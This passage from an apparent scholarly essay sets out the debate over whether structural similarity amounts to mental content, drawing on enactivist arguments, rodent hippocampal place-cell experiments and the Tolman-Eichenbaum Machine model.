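If they are right, something in the brain registers a mistake as a mistake, which revision alone would not show. But the signal concerns only the prediction, not the model that produced it. "4 decibels too low" is equally correct whether the model is wrong about how loudly tigers growl, the walker has misjudged the distance, or the wind is carrying the sound. To treat the error as a fault in the model, a brain would also need to track how well that model has predicted on other occasions. Estimates of precision partly serve as such a record, since a system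 that learns them will rely less on predictions that keep failing.

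## Radical enactivism's objection that similarity is not content

An error signal that correctly indicates "4 decibels too low" has content because it could have been incorrect. In *Radicalizing enactivism*, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin (2013) argue that nothing in the basic workings of a mind is correct or incorrect in this way. Enactivists explain minds mainly through how living things interact with their surroundings, and many of them distrust talk of inner representations. Hutto and Myin's version is radical because they deny that basic minds have any content. On this view, a frog can catch a fly and a person can catch a ball without content.

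### The hard problem of content

The argument starts with the book's definition of information, which Miłkowski (2015) quotes in *The Hard Problem of Content*. One state of affairs carries information about another if the two covary lawfully, or at least reliably enough. The rings in a trunk carry information about a tree's age, because trees in cool climates usually add one ring a year. Occasionally a tree adds two, and foresters call the extra one a false ring. If a forester counts 41 rings and says that a 40-year-old tree is 41, the mistake is hers and not the tree's, because only her statement can be true or false.

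Hutto and Myin's argument is roughly this:

1. A state has content only if it presents something as being a certain way, and so can be true or false, or accurate or inaccurate.
2. To explain basic cognition, scientists have only natural relations such as covariation to work with.
3. Covariation is not content.
4. So basic minds have no content.

The hard problem of content is to explain how natural relations could yield conditions of truth or accuracy. Miłkowski thinks philosophers solved it decades ago, but he accepts the third step. Covariation, like similarity, is symmetric, yet nobody thinks that a tree's age represents its rings. Besides, a relation holds only between things that exist. When a walker wrongly thinks there is a tiger behind the grass, there is no tiger there for her thought to covary with.

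The conclusion doesn't strictly follow. Physicists in 1900 couldn't explain how the sun kept shining, but that gave them no reason to doubt that it did. Everybody could see the sun shining, though, whereas whether a frog's inner states have content is what is in dispute. The argument therefore works better as a demand that anyone who explains behaviour by inner content also explain where the content comes from. Miłkowski thinks even this asks too much of scientists, who also rely on measurement without first giving a theory of what measurement is. That seems fair to the scientists, but philosophers who claim to have a theory of content still have to meet the demand.

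### Directed at flies without describing them

Hutto and Myin argue that the frog's snap is directed at flies because evolution shaped the response through the frog's ancestors' dealings with flies. This doesn't imply that anything in the frog describes flies. If they are right, the long-disputed question of whether the frog's brain represents a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing has no answer, because each option is a description. A frog that snaps at a pellet has failed to do what the response evolved to do, but it hasn't misdescribed the pellet.

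On this view, content comes later, with language and culture. *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* (Lee and Calder, 2023) summarizes the view as saying that there is content only once people share norms that settle what counts as getting something right. For example, if a child calls a plush toy a tiger, somebody will tell her it isn't one, even if she is happy with the toy. Her remark is wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on whether she got what she wanted.

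Some of the criticism comes from other enactivists. Hutto and Myin's second book, *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), presents a natural history of the mind that has no gaps but does have what they call a kink, because minds capable of contentful thought differ in kind from all others. *From Deed to Word* draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that the kink is unnecessary, because practices that involve content are only a further extension of action. Noë, whose own enactive theory Hutto and Myin had criticized, thinks they sidestep the problem and end up as eliminativists. That label fits their view of basic minds, but they don't deny that people have contentful thoughts.

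Two assessments of language models come from the wider enactive tradition rather than from Hutto and Myin. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, argue that sensational claims about the models' linguistic abilities rest on the unfounded assumptions that a language is a distinct and complete thing and that data can capture all of it. Durt, Fuchs and Froese (2023), in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, concede more. They hold that common patterns of use contain much of meaning, which is why a model of those patterns can write so well, but that written words are only one part of how people use language. Both assessments are about language and understanding, and a network could fall short in both and still contain a structure that matches something in the world.

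### Why a better match doesn't help

Defenders of structural representations already agree that covariation isn't enough for content, but they hope that structural similarity is. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto, in *Similarity-Based Cognition*, reconstruct the defenders' argument as follows. A vehicle's physical properties make it structurally similar to a target. It can mirror the target more or less accurately, so it has accuracy conditions. Whatever has accuracy conditions has content, so the vehicle has content.

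The argument is weakest in its use of the word "accurately". Two things can match more or less closely without either being accurate. A man may look a lot like his older brother without being a picture of him, accurate or inaccurate.

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto illustrate the objection with the tides. People can work out the Moon's position from the sea level because changes in one correspond to changes in the other. Their conclusions may be false, and would be unreliable if the correspondence failed. But the sea level itself has no content about the Moon that could be true or false. In general, even if people can use the similarity between A and B to say true or false things about B, it doesn't follow that A has content about B.

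This objection is compatible with most of what neuroscientists report. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto accept that structures in the brain may match the surroundings and that the match may help an animal succeed. They read the evidence about place cells in rats this way. But they reject the claim that exploiting a similarity makes the structure something that can be true or false. The tides don't quite test that claim, because the sea doesn't use its level to deal with the Moon.

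### Prediction without content

Hutto extended the argument to predictive processing in an article that appeared in print in 2018. His main target was Andy Clark, who distinguishes people's conscious guesses from their brains' automatic guessing. Piekarski (2017), in *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game*, reports that Hutto thinks only the conscious guesses have content. On Hutto's view, the brain has contentless, embodied expectations rather than predictions. Someone coming downstairs in the dark may put her foot down hard for a step that isn't there. Hutto could say that her leg was set for another step without anything in her nervous system representing that there was one.

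He also doubts that a brain could begin guessing about the world. Clark thinks that trying to predict the next signal is enough to get the brain started, and calls this "bootstrap heaven". Hutto thinks it is closer to hell, since a brain would already need some content to guess with. But language models start training with random weights, which nobody supposes to mean anything, and training still reduces the loss. Learning to predict can therefore begin without content, though whether it produces any is still the hard problem.

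An example from Anderson supports Hutto's position. Bayes' theorem was useful early on for aiming artillery, and it is still used to set the parameters of automatic targeting computers, which don't believe anything.

Piekarski objects that Hutto can't assign content to the person and deny it to the brain if, in a hierarchy, predictions at lower levels depend on the content of predictions at higher levels. He supports this with a model in which representations of possible actions compete in many brain areas, and a decision emerges when enough of the areas agree. But Hutto would deny that the higher levels of the brain have content to pass down. And even where a contentful belief affects a lower process, that process need not have content. If a woman reads that frost is coming and turns up her thermostat, her belief changes the thermostat's setting without giving the thermostat any content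 about the weather.

### Orlandi's biases

The philosopher Nico Orlandi reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the parts of the theory. Orlandi argues in *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception* that Bayesian theories don't provide a good solution to the inverse problem, and in *Predictive perceptual systems* (2018) that a system using predictive coding isn't a Bayesian system. As Facchin summarizes the argument, each of the priors, predictions and other parts, taken individually, turns out to be either a detector or a bias, and neither functions as a representation.

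The tiger example shows how a prior might be only a bias. With the natural logarithm of the odds, Bayes' rule becomes simple addition:

ln(new odds) = ln(old odds) + ln(likelihood ratio)

The prior odds of 9 to 1 become ln 9, or 2.197, and the shape's stillness becomes ln(0.2 / 0.9), or −1.504. They add up to 0.693, or ln 2, which is the same 2 to 1 as before. A single unit could get this result by adding 2.197 to whatever evidence comes in. Engineers call such a constant in an artificial network a bias. It tilts the unit towards one answer, as a sloping floor sends a ball towards one wall without describing where balls usually are.

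Kiefer and Hohwy agree that a prior isn't much like a map. But they say the same of any single part of a generative model, because it is the whole network of hypotheses that represents the world. The number 2.197 relates to tigers only through the unit's connections. They give the same answer to Orlandi's claim that the states between the eye and the high-level hypotheses merely indicate their immediate causes. Each state's link to its immediate causes, they say, is part of the wider role that gives the state its content.

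Kiefer and Hohwy's second reply is that Orlandi gives only half an explanation. Orlandi relies on studies of the regularities in natural scenes. If a certain pattern on the retina nearly always comes from a single edge, then the pattern and the regularity seem to explain why people see a single edge, and priors in the head look redundant. Kiefer and Hohwy object that this shows why seeing one edge would be the right response, but not how the brain produces that response. Orlandi can answer that suitable biases and detectors produce it. Kiefer and Hohwy reply that explaining how they do so is the hard part, and that researchers who try end up describing an inner model.

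This is a strong reply to Orlandi, but it doesn't answer Hutto. He can grant that the whole network matches the world and that the match explains the response, and still ask why a matching network should count as accurate. Kiefer and Hohwy say that anyone who dismisses content as a gloss must at least sketch an explanation without it. Hutto could meet that demand by giving Kiefer and Hohwy's own explanation with "accurate" replaced by "well matched".

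### Whether function solves the problem

Miłkowski mainly objects that Hutto and Myin attack a theory hardly anybody holds. They treat covariation as the only natural kind of information, when there is also structural similarity and what he calls control information, which depends on how a signal changes what its receiver is ready to do. He doesn't think any of these amounts to content. On most existing theories, a function turns them into content.

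His chief example is Dretske's account of how a state can be false. If the frog's bug detector has the function of indicating flies at a certain spot, then its firing means that there is a fly there. If a pellet sets it off, it doesn't indicate a fly, since there isn't one, but indicating flies is still its function. The firing therefore still means that there is a fly there, and is false, so falsehood depends on truth in the way that a malfunction depends on a function.

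Hutto and Myin accept that evolution gives inner states functions, but they don't accept that failing at a function amounts to being false. A heart that stops pumping, for example, isn't false. Miłkowski could reply that this cell, unlike a heart, has the function of indicating something. But frogs with the cell did better because it made them snap at the right moments, which can be described without mentioning indication. Ramsey's firing pin is also a problem, because it too satisfies Dretske's definition. Miłkowski's full view also requires that the information control what the system does and that the system evaluate that information, which brings him close to Gładziejewski's condition that a system be able to detect its own errors.

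Miłkowski has a better argument about language. Nobody can coherently deny that anything is ever true, since the denial would then not be true either. So Hutto and Myin must allow that sentences have content, and they do. But Miłkowski points out that there is no complete theory of truth for English. The logician Alfred Tarski defined truth for formal languages and insisted that his definition didn't work for natural ones. For English, we have simple cases, such as "snow is white", which is true if and only if snow is white. Miłkowski says vision scientists can give similar conditions for simple perceptual states. He thinks Hutto and Myin must therefore accept content in both language and perception or reject it in both.

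Radical enactivists can reply that a community's norms supply what an isolated brain lacks. But people correcting one another is also a natural process, so radical enactivists need to explain why natural relations among many people can amount to content if those inside one frog can't. This is the kink again, and it is probably the hardest part of the radical view to defend.

Ramsey has argued more recently that the hard problem of content is neither hard nor really about content. In his view, the features of content that seem mysterious are ordinary features of things with functions. A mousetrap is for catching mice even in a house without any, and he thinks a brain state can similarly be about a tiger that doesn't exist. He also thinks philosophers have wrongly started from content to explain how a brain state functions as a representation, when a good theory of that function should explain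 how content arises. An enactivist can agree about mousetraps but reply that they aren't true or false. The comparison makes it less mysterious that a state can be about something that doesn't exist, but it doesn't explain how a state can be accurate or inaccurate.

### Accuracy, or only a good fit

In *Structural representation and the two problems of content*, Lee (2019) divides the question of content in two. The hard problem is why we should think that a structure has any content at all. The content determination problem is why it represents one thing and not another, as when a map of Sydney happens to match part of New York. Lee and Calder think the second is manageable, because one can add a theory of functions or look at the task. For example, a rat may apply a map it formed in one maze to a new maze. The new maze is then the target, the old one gives the content, and the map is accurate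 to the extent that the two mazes overlap.

In response to the hard problem of content, Lee and Calder concede that similarity alone isn't content. They say there is content when a system has a task, the outcome depends on an inner structure that resembles something relevant to the task, and success depends on how close the resemblance is. On their account, the structure is accurate if it matches that thing as the task requires. They see no more mystery in this than in explaining how tourists use the Underground map to get around London.

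The dispute depends on this step. Tonneau's key meets those three requirements, but a badly cut key isn't false. Lee and Calder would exclude the key, as Gładziejewski does, because it fails the conditions on decoupling and error detection. But an enactivist will ask why adding these abilities should turn a bad fit into a false description.

Suppose Anderson's targeting computer stores a distance of 2,000 metres, but the target is 2,200 metres away and the shell lands 200 metres short. We could predict this miss by saying that the stored distance was wrong by 200 metres. We could also predict it without mentioning content, by saying that the setting was 200 below the one that would have hit.

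The accurate setting and the setting that hits the target differ if the gun has a worn barrel that drops every shell 100 metres short. To hit a target at 2,200 metres, the setting must then be 2,300. If the same number also controls an alarm for targets within 2,250 metres, a setting of 2,300 hits the target but wrongly keeps the alarm silent. Only 2,200 would serve both purposes if everything else worked properly. That is a good reason to treat 2,200 as the accurate value and to attribute the miss at that setting to the barrel. An enactivist could still speak of the setting that would succeed in every use if the other parts worked properly, but it is hard to see how this differs from accuracy.

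Part of the objection remains. The engineers who built the computer may have given its numbers a meaning, which nobody did for the brain. A sentence can also be false when nothing depends on it, such as a wrong guess about how often Napoleon sneezed on his tenth birthday, and an account of accuracy based on success doesn't cover such cases. Williams suggests that doubts about content mostly concern the kind that sentences have, and may not apply to maps in the head. Hutto and Myin would answer that changing the kind of content doesn't help if the question is whether there is any. But if content must have all the features of a sentence's truth, a map in the brain was never likely to qualify.

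### What each side thinks is at stake

If content requires a human user, Lee and Calder are willing to give up the word "content". They say scientists can instead call what brain structures have "schmontent", and call the structures "schmaccurate" when they match well enough to cause success. This would preserve nearly everything that matters to the explanation, and the dispute would be mostly about terminology.

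Enactivists might accept the offer, since it gives them most of what they asked for. They think that anyone who ascribes content to basic minds credits a frog with something only people with a shared language have. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto add that ascribing content explains nothing unless the content itself affects what happens. They cite Mark Sprevak's point that otherwise one might as well describe a causal relay with the same effects.

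Their opponents think that a whole area of science becomes hard to describe without some such notion. Miłkowski cites Tyler Burge's argument that accuracy is one of the crucial properties of perceptual states in models of early vision. Coelho Mollo (2015), in *Being clear on content*, argues that cognitive science depends on a kind of content that need not involve beliefs or desires, so it would be a mistake to recognize only the content of full-blown thoughts. Schlicht and Starzak (2019) ask what all the neural processing behind perception is for if it doesn't produce representations. Hutto's answer would be that it gets the animal ready for what is coming. But if the animal prepares for things it can't currently sense, and changes its preparations when they turn out badly, its readiness would have most of the features that made Gładziejewski want to use the word "representation".

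## Hippocampal maps in animals: recordings and interventions

Philosophers on both sides of the debate over structural representation treat the rat's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is important for navigation and for memory of events, as the test case. They do so because neuroscientists know which of its cells might make up a map, can record hundreds of these cells at once, and can switch some of them on to see what the animal does. Critics complain that nobody has found the parts of a generative model in a brain, but this complaint is harder to make about the hippocampus.

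### Tolman's rats and O'Keefe's cells

In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats find their way with "cognitive maps". Many of his colleagues thought that rats learned a maze as a chain of responses strengthened by food. But in some experiments, rats wandered through a maze for days without finding food, and once there was food at the end, they quickly did as well as rats that had always found it there. They had apparently learned the layout without a reward. In another experiment, rats learned a roundabout route to food. The experimenters then blocked it and opened 18 paths that fanned out in different directions. The path the rats chose most often pointed almost straight at where the food had been. However, a lamp near the food may have served as a beacon, which makes this second result weaker evidence for a map.

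John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported in 1971 that some neurons in the hippocampus fired only or mainly when a rat was in a particular part of the testing platform. These neurons are now called place cells, and the area where a cell fires is its place field. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel argued in their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map* that place cells are the basis of the map Tolman had proposed. On their view, the map represents where places are relative to one another, not relative to the animal.

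Grid cells, described in 2005, are in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Each fires at many places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor, and many researchers think grid cells help an animal keep track of distance. The philosophical argument is mostly about place cells.

### Co-activation and nearness

A place cell on its own looks like a receptor. It fires when the rat is in a certain spot, as the frog's cell fires when there is a fly. For a collection of place cells to be a map, some relation among the cells has to match a relation among the places. Williams, in his paper on language models, gives the usual proposal, which is that cells for adjacent places have strong excitatory connections and so tend to be active together. If f(a) is the place field of cell a, the claim is roughly:

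if a is more co-active with b than with c, then f(a) is nearer to f(b) than to f(c)

Co-activation alone proves little, though. If someone walked down a corridor lined with detectors whose ranges overlapped, neighbouring detectors would go off together even if no wire connected them. Similarly, place cells with overlapping fields will fire together whenever a rat runs through the overlap, even if nothing in the rat uses this co-activation.

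Shea made a similar point in 2014, observing that the navigation mechanism he was considering depended on each cell firing at the right location, not on any relation between the cells. His 2018 book is more favourable to maps because it considers what the cells do when the rat is outside their place fields. Suppose place fields lie 20 centimetres apart, and a rat can reach food by a route of 2 metres or one of 3 metres. If activity spreads from cell to cell in 5 milliseconds, it reaches the food cells in 50 milliseconds by the short route and 75 by the long one. A rat that took the route along which activity arrived first would be exploiting the match between co-activation and nearness. Several models of route planning work roughly this way, so the question is whether rats plan routes like this too.

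### Sequences before a journey

Adam Johnson and David Redish found a hint of this in 2007. Their rats often paused at the last junction of a maze, where a wrong turn meant running about 3 metres before they could try again. As Segundo-Ortin and Hutto recount, during these pauses the place cells for one branch fired in sequence, followed by those for the other, whichever way the rat was facing.

The best-known recordings come from Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, in which four rats foraged in an open arena 2 metres square with 36 wells. On each trial, a rat first had to find liquid chocolate in an unpredictable well, and could then get more from a "home" well, which stayed the same all day and changed the next. For the first 19 trials of each day, the search never ended at the same well twice, so every trip home was a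 new combination of start and finish. The rats took shorter paths home than to the unpredictable wells, which showed that they remembered where home was.

Pfeiffer and Foster recorded between 103 and 250 active cells in each of eight sessions. When a rat stopped moving, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path across the arena. Such sequences are called replay because researchers first saw them repeat earlier journeys. The 2,028 replays in this study lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 centimetres and 2 metres. Each was more orderly than expected by chance, based on a comparison with shuffled data (P ≤ 0.02).

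Sequences that began away from home ended at home more often than anywhere else, even though the rats had spent more time in some other parts of the arena. The sequences also matched the rat's upcoming route better than the one it had just taken, including in the first 19 trials. When a rat went somewhere other than home, the sequence matched that route instead, and home appeared in it less.

A rat can't have been replaying a trip it had never made, so these results are good evidence that the cells do more than repeat the past. They don't show that the rat went home because of the sequence, since something else in the brain might choose the route and produce both the sequence and the run. In a later review, *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, Pfeiffer (2018) allowed that replay might help store memories, guide future behaviour, or be an incidental product of pre-existing connections.

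More recent recordings have the same limitation. According to *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026), earlier studies mostly used one fixed goal, or goals that the animals reached by different routes, which made it hard to tell how the goal itself affects the sequences. The new study examined the three seconds before animals set off and found sequences that differed depending on the upcoming destination.

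### Switching on place cells

To find out whether place cells affect what an animal does, researchers have to change the cells' activity. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) did this with light in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*. Their mice, with heads fixed, ran on a wheel to move along a 2-metre track in virtual reality. To earn sugar water, a mouse had to spend three seconds in a reward zone near the end of the track and lick at least three times. More than ten licks elsewhere ended the trial.

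The team recorded about 600 cells per session and picked out those with place fields in the reward zone or near the start. They then activated one group of cells for about a second whenever the mouse crossed the middle of the track.

| Cells activated | Mice and sessions | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-zone place cells | 8 mice, 12 sessions | More licking in the middle of the track |
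| Start-zone place cells | 7 mice, 9 sessions | No extra licking, but more time beyond the reward zone |
| Cells that were not place cells | 6 mice, 10 sessions | No detectable change in either |
| None | 9 mice, 12 sessions | No detectable change in licking |

On average, only about 15 reward-zone cells responded to the light. Licking increased more in sessions where more of them responded, and the number of cells accounted for about a third of the variation in the increase. General excitement of the hippocampus can't explain the increase, because more cells responded in the sessions with non-place cells. Robinson and colleagues estimate that one or two of the cells they activated may have coded for reward rather than place, which seems too few to account for the result.

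Place cells influence behaviour, but that alone doesn't make them a map. The mouse licked when its reward-zone cells fired, much as a frog would snap if somebody stimulated its bug detector.

The start-zone result is harder to explain in terms of receptors. These mice tended to overshoot after the light had gone off, as if they thought they had further to go. The researchers suggest that the light set back the animal's estimate of how far it had come, and that the sights along the track didn't fully correct the estimate. That would mean the cells have positions in an ordered series. However, start-zone cells normally fire while a mouse is running fast and hardly licking, so a lingering signal to keep running might also have made the mice overshoot.

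### Rats that move by place-cell activity alone

In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) had rats move through a virtual arena by activating their own place cells. Each rat first ran to goals in the arena on a treadmill for about 40 minutes, while the researchers trained a computer to estimate the rat's location from its hippocampal activity. They then disconnected the treadmill and used the computer's estimate to set the rat's position in the arena. To reach a goal, the rat had to produce the hippocampal activity that normally went with being there.

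Three rats could do this and a fourth couldn't. The three took 15.1 seconds per trip on average, compared with 6.9 seconds on foot, although the processing added a few seconds. When the researchers kept the rats' paths but shuffled the goals, the simulated trips took much longer, so the rats were heading for the goals rather than reaching them by chance. In a second task, the rat stayed in the centre of the arena and used its place cells to move an object to a goal and hold it there. In 34 of the 38 periods when a rat kept the treadmill still for at least eight seconds, it was successfully moving the object to the goal or holding it there.

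These rats could see the goal throughout, as well as the effects of their brain activity. Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) removed both visual cues in *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*. Six rats explored a Y-shaped maze and then stayed near a port in the centre, from which they couldn't see the ends of the arms. When a rat's place cells showed the activity associated with the target, the end of one particular arm, a tone sounded and the rat could collect a reward at the port. Activity for the target became about twice as common as in sessions that rewarded head turns, but activity for the base of the same arm didn't increase.

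Between 65 and 75 per cent of the rewarded events contained only the target or jumped straight to it, and at most 4 per cent ran along the whole arm. This is a small difficulty for planning models in which activity spreads from each place to its neighbours, because a rat can evidently activate the cells for a distant place without first activating those for the places between. But remembering a place may be a different process from working out how to get there.

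### How the experiments bear on the four conditions

Recordings are the main way to test for structural similarity, the first of Gładziejewski's conditions. The computer in Lai's experiment accounted for 78 to 88 per cent of the variation in a running rat's position, but it would have done so even if each cell were an isolated detector. Co-activation at rest is better evidence, because the rat isn't passing through the places. *Disrupted hippocampal replay is associated with reduced offline map stabilisation* (2026) examined it in mice with a version of Alzheimer's disease. Bursts of hippocampal activity were as frequent as in healthy mice, but fewer of them traced a recognizable path, and the cells fired together in a less consistent pattern. The poorer the quality of this activity, the less the mice's place fields stabilized. This suggests that co-activation helps to maintain the map, although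 the disease also has many other effects.

Robinson and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that place cells guide action. The evidence about replay is more mixed. Most replay occurs during sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of fast electrical activity. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (2018) describes an experiment in which rats learned the location of food more slowly when researchers interrupted these ripples during sleep than when they applied the same stimulation between ripples. But Deceuninck, Kloosterman and colleagues (2024), in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, interrupted ripples while rats were awake and found no effect on their memory for places. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals could still take new routes to a familiar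 goal without the hippocampus, so some navigation doesn't require it.

The third condition is that the structure can guide action when the target is absent. Coulter's rats activated cells for a place they couldn't see, but they were rewarded for the activity itself and didn't have to go anywhere. In Lai's experiment the activity did move the rat, but the goal was in view and a machine supplied the link between cells and movement. Pfeiffer and Foster's sequences came before real journeys to an unmarked well, but nobody intervened on the sequences. Settling the matter would take one experiment that tests whether intervening on the activity changes where a rat goes when its goal is out of view and no machine links the cells to movement.

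Error detection has the least support. One way to look for it is to compare trials that animals get right with trials they get wrong. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* (2021), rats had to remember a reward location, and their place cells increasingly traced the path ahead as they approached it. This happened on both correct and incorrect trials, so the increase alone can't show whether the rats detected a mistake. Lai's rats corrected their activity until they reached the goal, but they were correcting their position, and the layout of the map could have stayed the same. To test whether rats recognize a faulty map, researchers would have to make the map wrong and see whether the rats repaired it.

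### Has anyone changed the relations between cells?

According to the theory, the relations between the cells matter, so the crucial experiment would change those relations and leave each cell's place field alone. In the two-route example, suppose someone strengthened the connections along the long, 3-metre route until each step took 3 milliseconds. Activity would then reach the food cells in 45 milliseconds by the long route and 50 by the short one, and the rat should choose the long one. If the cells were only receptors, the rat should choose as before. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski proposed this kind of test, but none of the experiments above carried it out.

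Robinson and colleagues used light to activate reward-zone cells when mice were in the middle of a track, so that these cells fired together with the cells for the middle. Over successive trials the mice began to slow down earlier, until they were slowing before the light came on. The mid-track cells may have become linked with the reward-zone cells, as if the two places had moved closer together. But the researchers suggest that the mid-track cells may instead have strengthened their connections to neurons outside the hippocampus that control behaviour, which would not require a map. Many place fields also shifted towards the middle of the track after the stimulation, so the individual cells had changed, as well as any links between them.

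Other researchers have disturbed the timing between cells. *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration* (2019) identified only three studies that linked poorer performance to damaged sequences of this kind. In one of them, David Robbe and György Buzsáki gave rats a drug that acts on cannabinoid receptors. The place fields remained essentially intact, but the cells no longer coordinated their timing properly, and the rats did much worse at alternating between two arms of a maze after a delay.

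This fits the theory well, since the individual cells still fired in their usual places and only their coordination suffered. But the drug could have impaired memory in other ways. *Optogenetic frequency scrambling of hippocampal theta oscillations dissociates working memory retrieval* (2023) was more targeted, using light to disrupt the rhythm that helps time hippocampal firing. Working memory got worse while the codes for place and time survived, but the light also directly altered the firing of about 6 per cent of the cells, which might explain the impairment.

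Timing isn't quite the relation the theory needs, either. In *Hippocampal CA1 replay becomes less prominent but more rigid without inputs* (2019), rats with damage to the entorhinal cortex had disordered timing of hippocampal firing while they ran, and running did less to enhance their replay afterwards. But the underlying pattern of which cells fired together at rest was unaffected, so an experiment can scramble the timing and leave much of the supposed map in place. Even if scrambling the timing harms performance, that shows only that coordination matters. A controlled distortion of the map that sent rats to a predictable wrong place would be far stronger evidence that they use its match with the maze.

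### A match without a map

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto deny that a match with the surroundings amounts to content, and they also doubt that anything in a rat's brain uses place cells as a map. Planning with a map means comparing routes and picking one, so place-cell sequences that run ahead of a rat would amount to planning only if some other part of the brain evaluated them. Johnson and Redish acknowledged that their recordings didn't show such evaluation. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto prefer the philosopher Shaun Gallagher's suggestion that the early firing is the first stage of the action itself.

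They are right that the evaluating mechanism is missing from the evidence. But Gallagher's suggestion looks less plausible now than it did in 2019. Coulter's rats repeatedly activated the cells for the end of an arm while staying at the central port, so the activity can't always be the beginning of a run to that place. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto could reply that the rats had learned a new action, that of producing whatever activity was rewarded. The activity would still be specific to a place that the rats could neither see nor reach from where they stood.

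Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, argue that experiments have already gone beyond this argument, because neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, answers that researchers may be able to observe neural activity with an electrode, but they need a theory to tell which activity is representational. Robinson's experiment supports Drayson, because everyone can agree that the light made cells fire and the mice lick, and still disagree about whether the cells represented the reward zone.

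It is also doubtful how map-like the cells are. In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Facchin argues that no part of a structural representation may stand for several things, and concludes that nobody has observed such a representation in the brain. Place cells respond to smells, touch and the timing of events as well as to places, and one cell can have unrelated place fields in different rooms. But a group of cells can specify a location even if no single cell does, and a symbol can mean different things on different maps if the reader knows which map she is using. Facchin's objection is strongest against the idea that each cell is like a dot on a map.

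A bigger worry is that the map may not represent space. *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward* (2025) moved a hidden reward zone to different parts of a 4.5-metre virtual track and found that groups of cells in the mouse hippocampus code the animal's experience relative to the reward. For these cells, the matching relation would be nearness to the reward, not nearness between fixed places. That could still be a structural match, but anyone who compared the cells only with the track's layout would misidentify the target.

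### Social and abstract spaces

Hippocampal cells might also map things that have no location. Dmitriy Aronov and colleagues reported in 2017 that when rats used a joystick to change the pitch of a tone, some hippocampal cells fired at particular pitches, much as place cells fire at particular places. Like recordings from a running rat, this result doesn't by itself show that the cells form a map, because separate pitch detectors would also fire in order as the tone rose.

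Seongmin Park, Douglas Miller and Erie Boorman looked for a map of social relations, an example that Williams mentions. In their 2021 study, people learned how a group of strangers ranked in competence and in popularity, and then compared pairs of these strangers while lying in a brain scanner. If competence is one axis of a graph and popularity the other, the line between any two strangers has a direction. The signal from the entorhinal cortex rose and fell six times over a full circle of directions, as expected if grid cells produced it, because their triangular pattern looks the same after every turn of 60 degrees.

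The result is intriguing, but the evidence is very indirect. A scanner measures blood oxygen across many neurons, so it can't show which cells were active together, and the experimenters didn't alter the signal to see whether people's judgements changed. They also chose the two scales and taught people the rankings, so the finding doesn't show that people mentally arrange their friends this way without being taught to.

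## Map-like codes in artificial networks that learn spaces and graphs

Nobody has yet changed the layout of a rat's internal map to test whether the rat then gets lost in a predictable way. Artificial networks are much easier to experiment on, because researchers can read and change every unit and know exactly what they trained the network to do. They can also test whether a network that only learns to predict its next input develops something like a map.

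### A machine that predicts what comes next

*The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (Whittington, Muller and colleagues, 2020) describes a model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex that learns from walks around graphs. At each step, the model receives an observation and the action that led to it, such as "north", and has to predict the next observation. It never receives the graph itself. Suppose it starts at a motorbike, goes east to a book, south to a table and west to a chair. If it now goes north, it should predict the motorbike, although it has never taken that step.

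Each step of the walk involves four operations:

1. The model updates its code for the current location, g, according to the action a. The new code is σ(g W_a), where W_a is a set of connection weights for that action and σ is a simple nonlinear function.
2. It retrieves from memory what it observed when it last had this location code, and predicts the same observation again.
3. It compares the prediction with the actual observation, x. During training, the error slowly adjusts W_a and the network's other weights.
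4. It multiplies every element of g by every element of x to form a combined code, p, and stores p by strengthening the connections between units that are active together.

If the location codes were coordinates, the walk would go through (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, −1) and (0, −1), and the step north would return to (0, 0), where the model saw the motorbike. But the model doesn't start with coordinates, so training has to find weights that give each place its own code, to keep memories from getting mixed up, and that produce the same code whenever the model returns to a place, whichever route it took. Similarly, in a family tree, "uncle" must change the code in the same way as "father" followed by "brother".

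The trained weights stay the same in every environment, while the memories are specific to each one. Once the model has learned how two-dimensional spaces work, it can therefore work out how the places in a new one are linked after visiting each place only once. In one of the paper's illustrations, 18 steps are enough to infer all 42 links. The model also learned orderings and family trees. After learning that Bob is Cat's brother and Cat is Fran's mother, it could infer that Fran is Bob's niece.

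This is a secluded generative model whose vehicle anyone can inspect. The model has to infer locations, which are the hidden causes of its observations. The vehicle is closer to a simulation than to a map, in Facchin's terms, because g is a single pattern of activity at any moment and the layout of the space appears in how one pattern leads to the next. The model's success depends on these transitions, since a wrong one would retrieve the wrong memory.

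These results depended on the setup as well as on prediction. The researchers designed the model to separate locations from observations and to use different weights for each action, and every action came correctly labelled. The model also had several parallel streams from the start, as *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) acknowledges when discussing its grid cells.

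### The cells that appeared

Some of the model's location units were active at points that formed a regular lattice, as grid cells are, and others were active in stripes, like the band cells found in rodents. Many of the combined units were active in only one area, like place cells. When the simulated animal tended to stay near walls or approach objects, the model developed units that, like certain rodent cells, responded to borders or to the distance and direction of an object.

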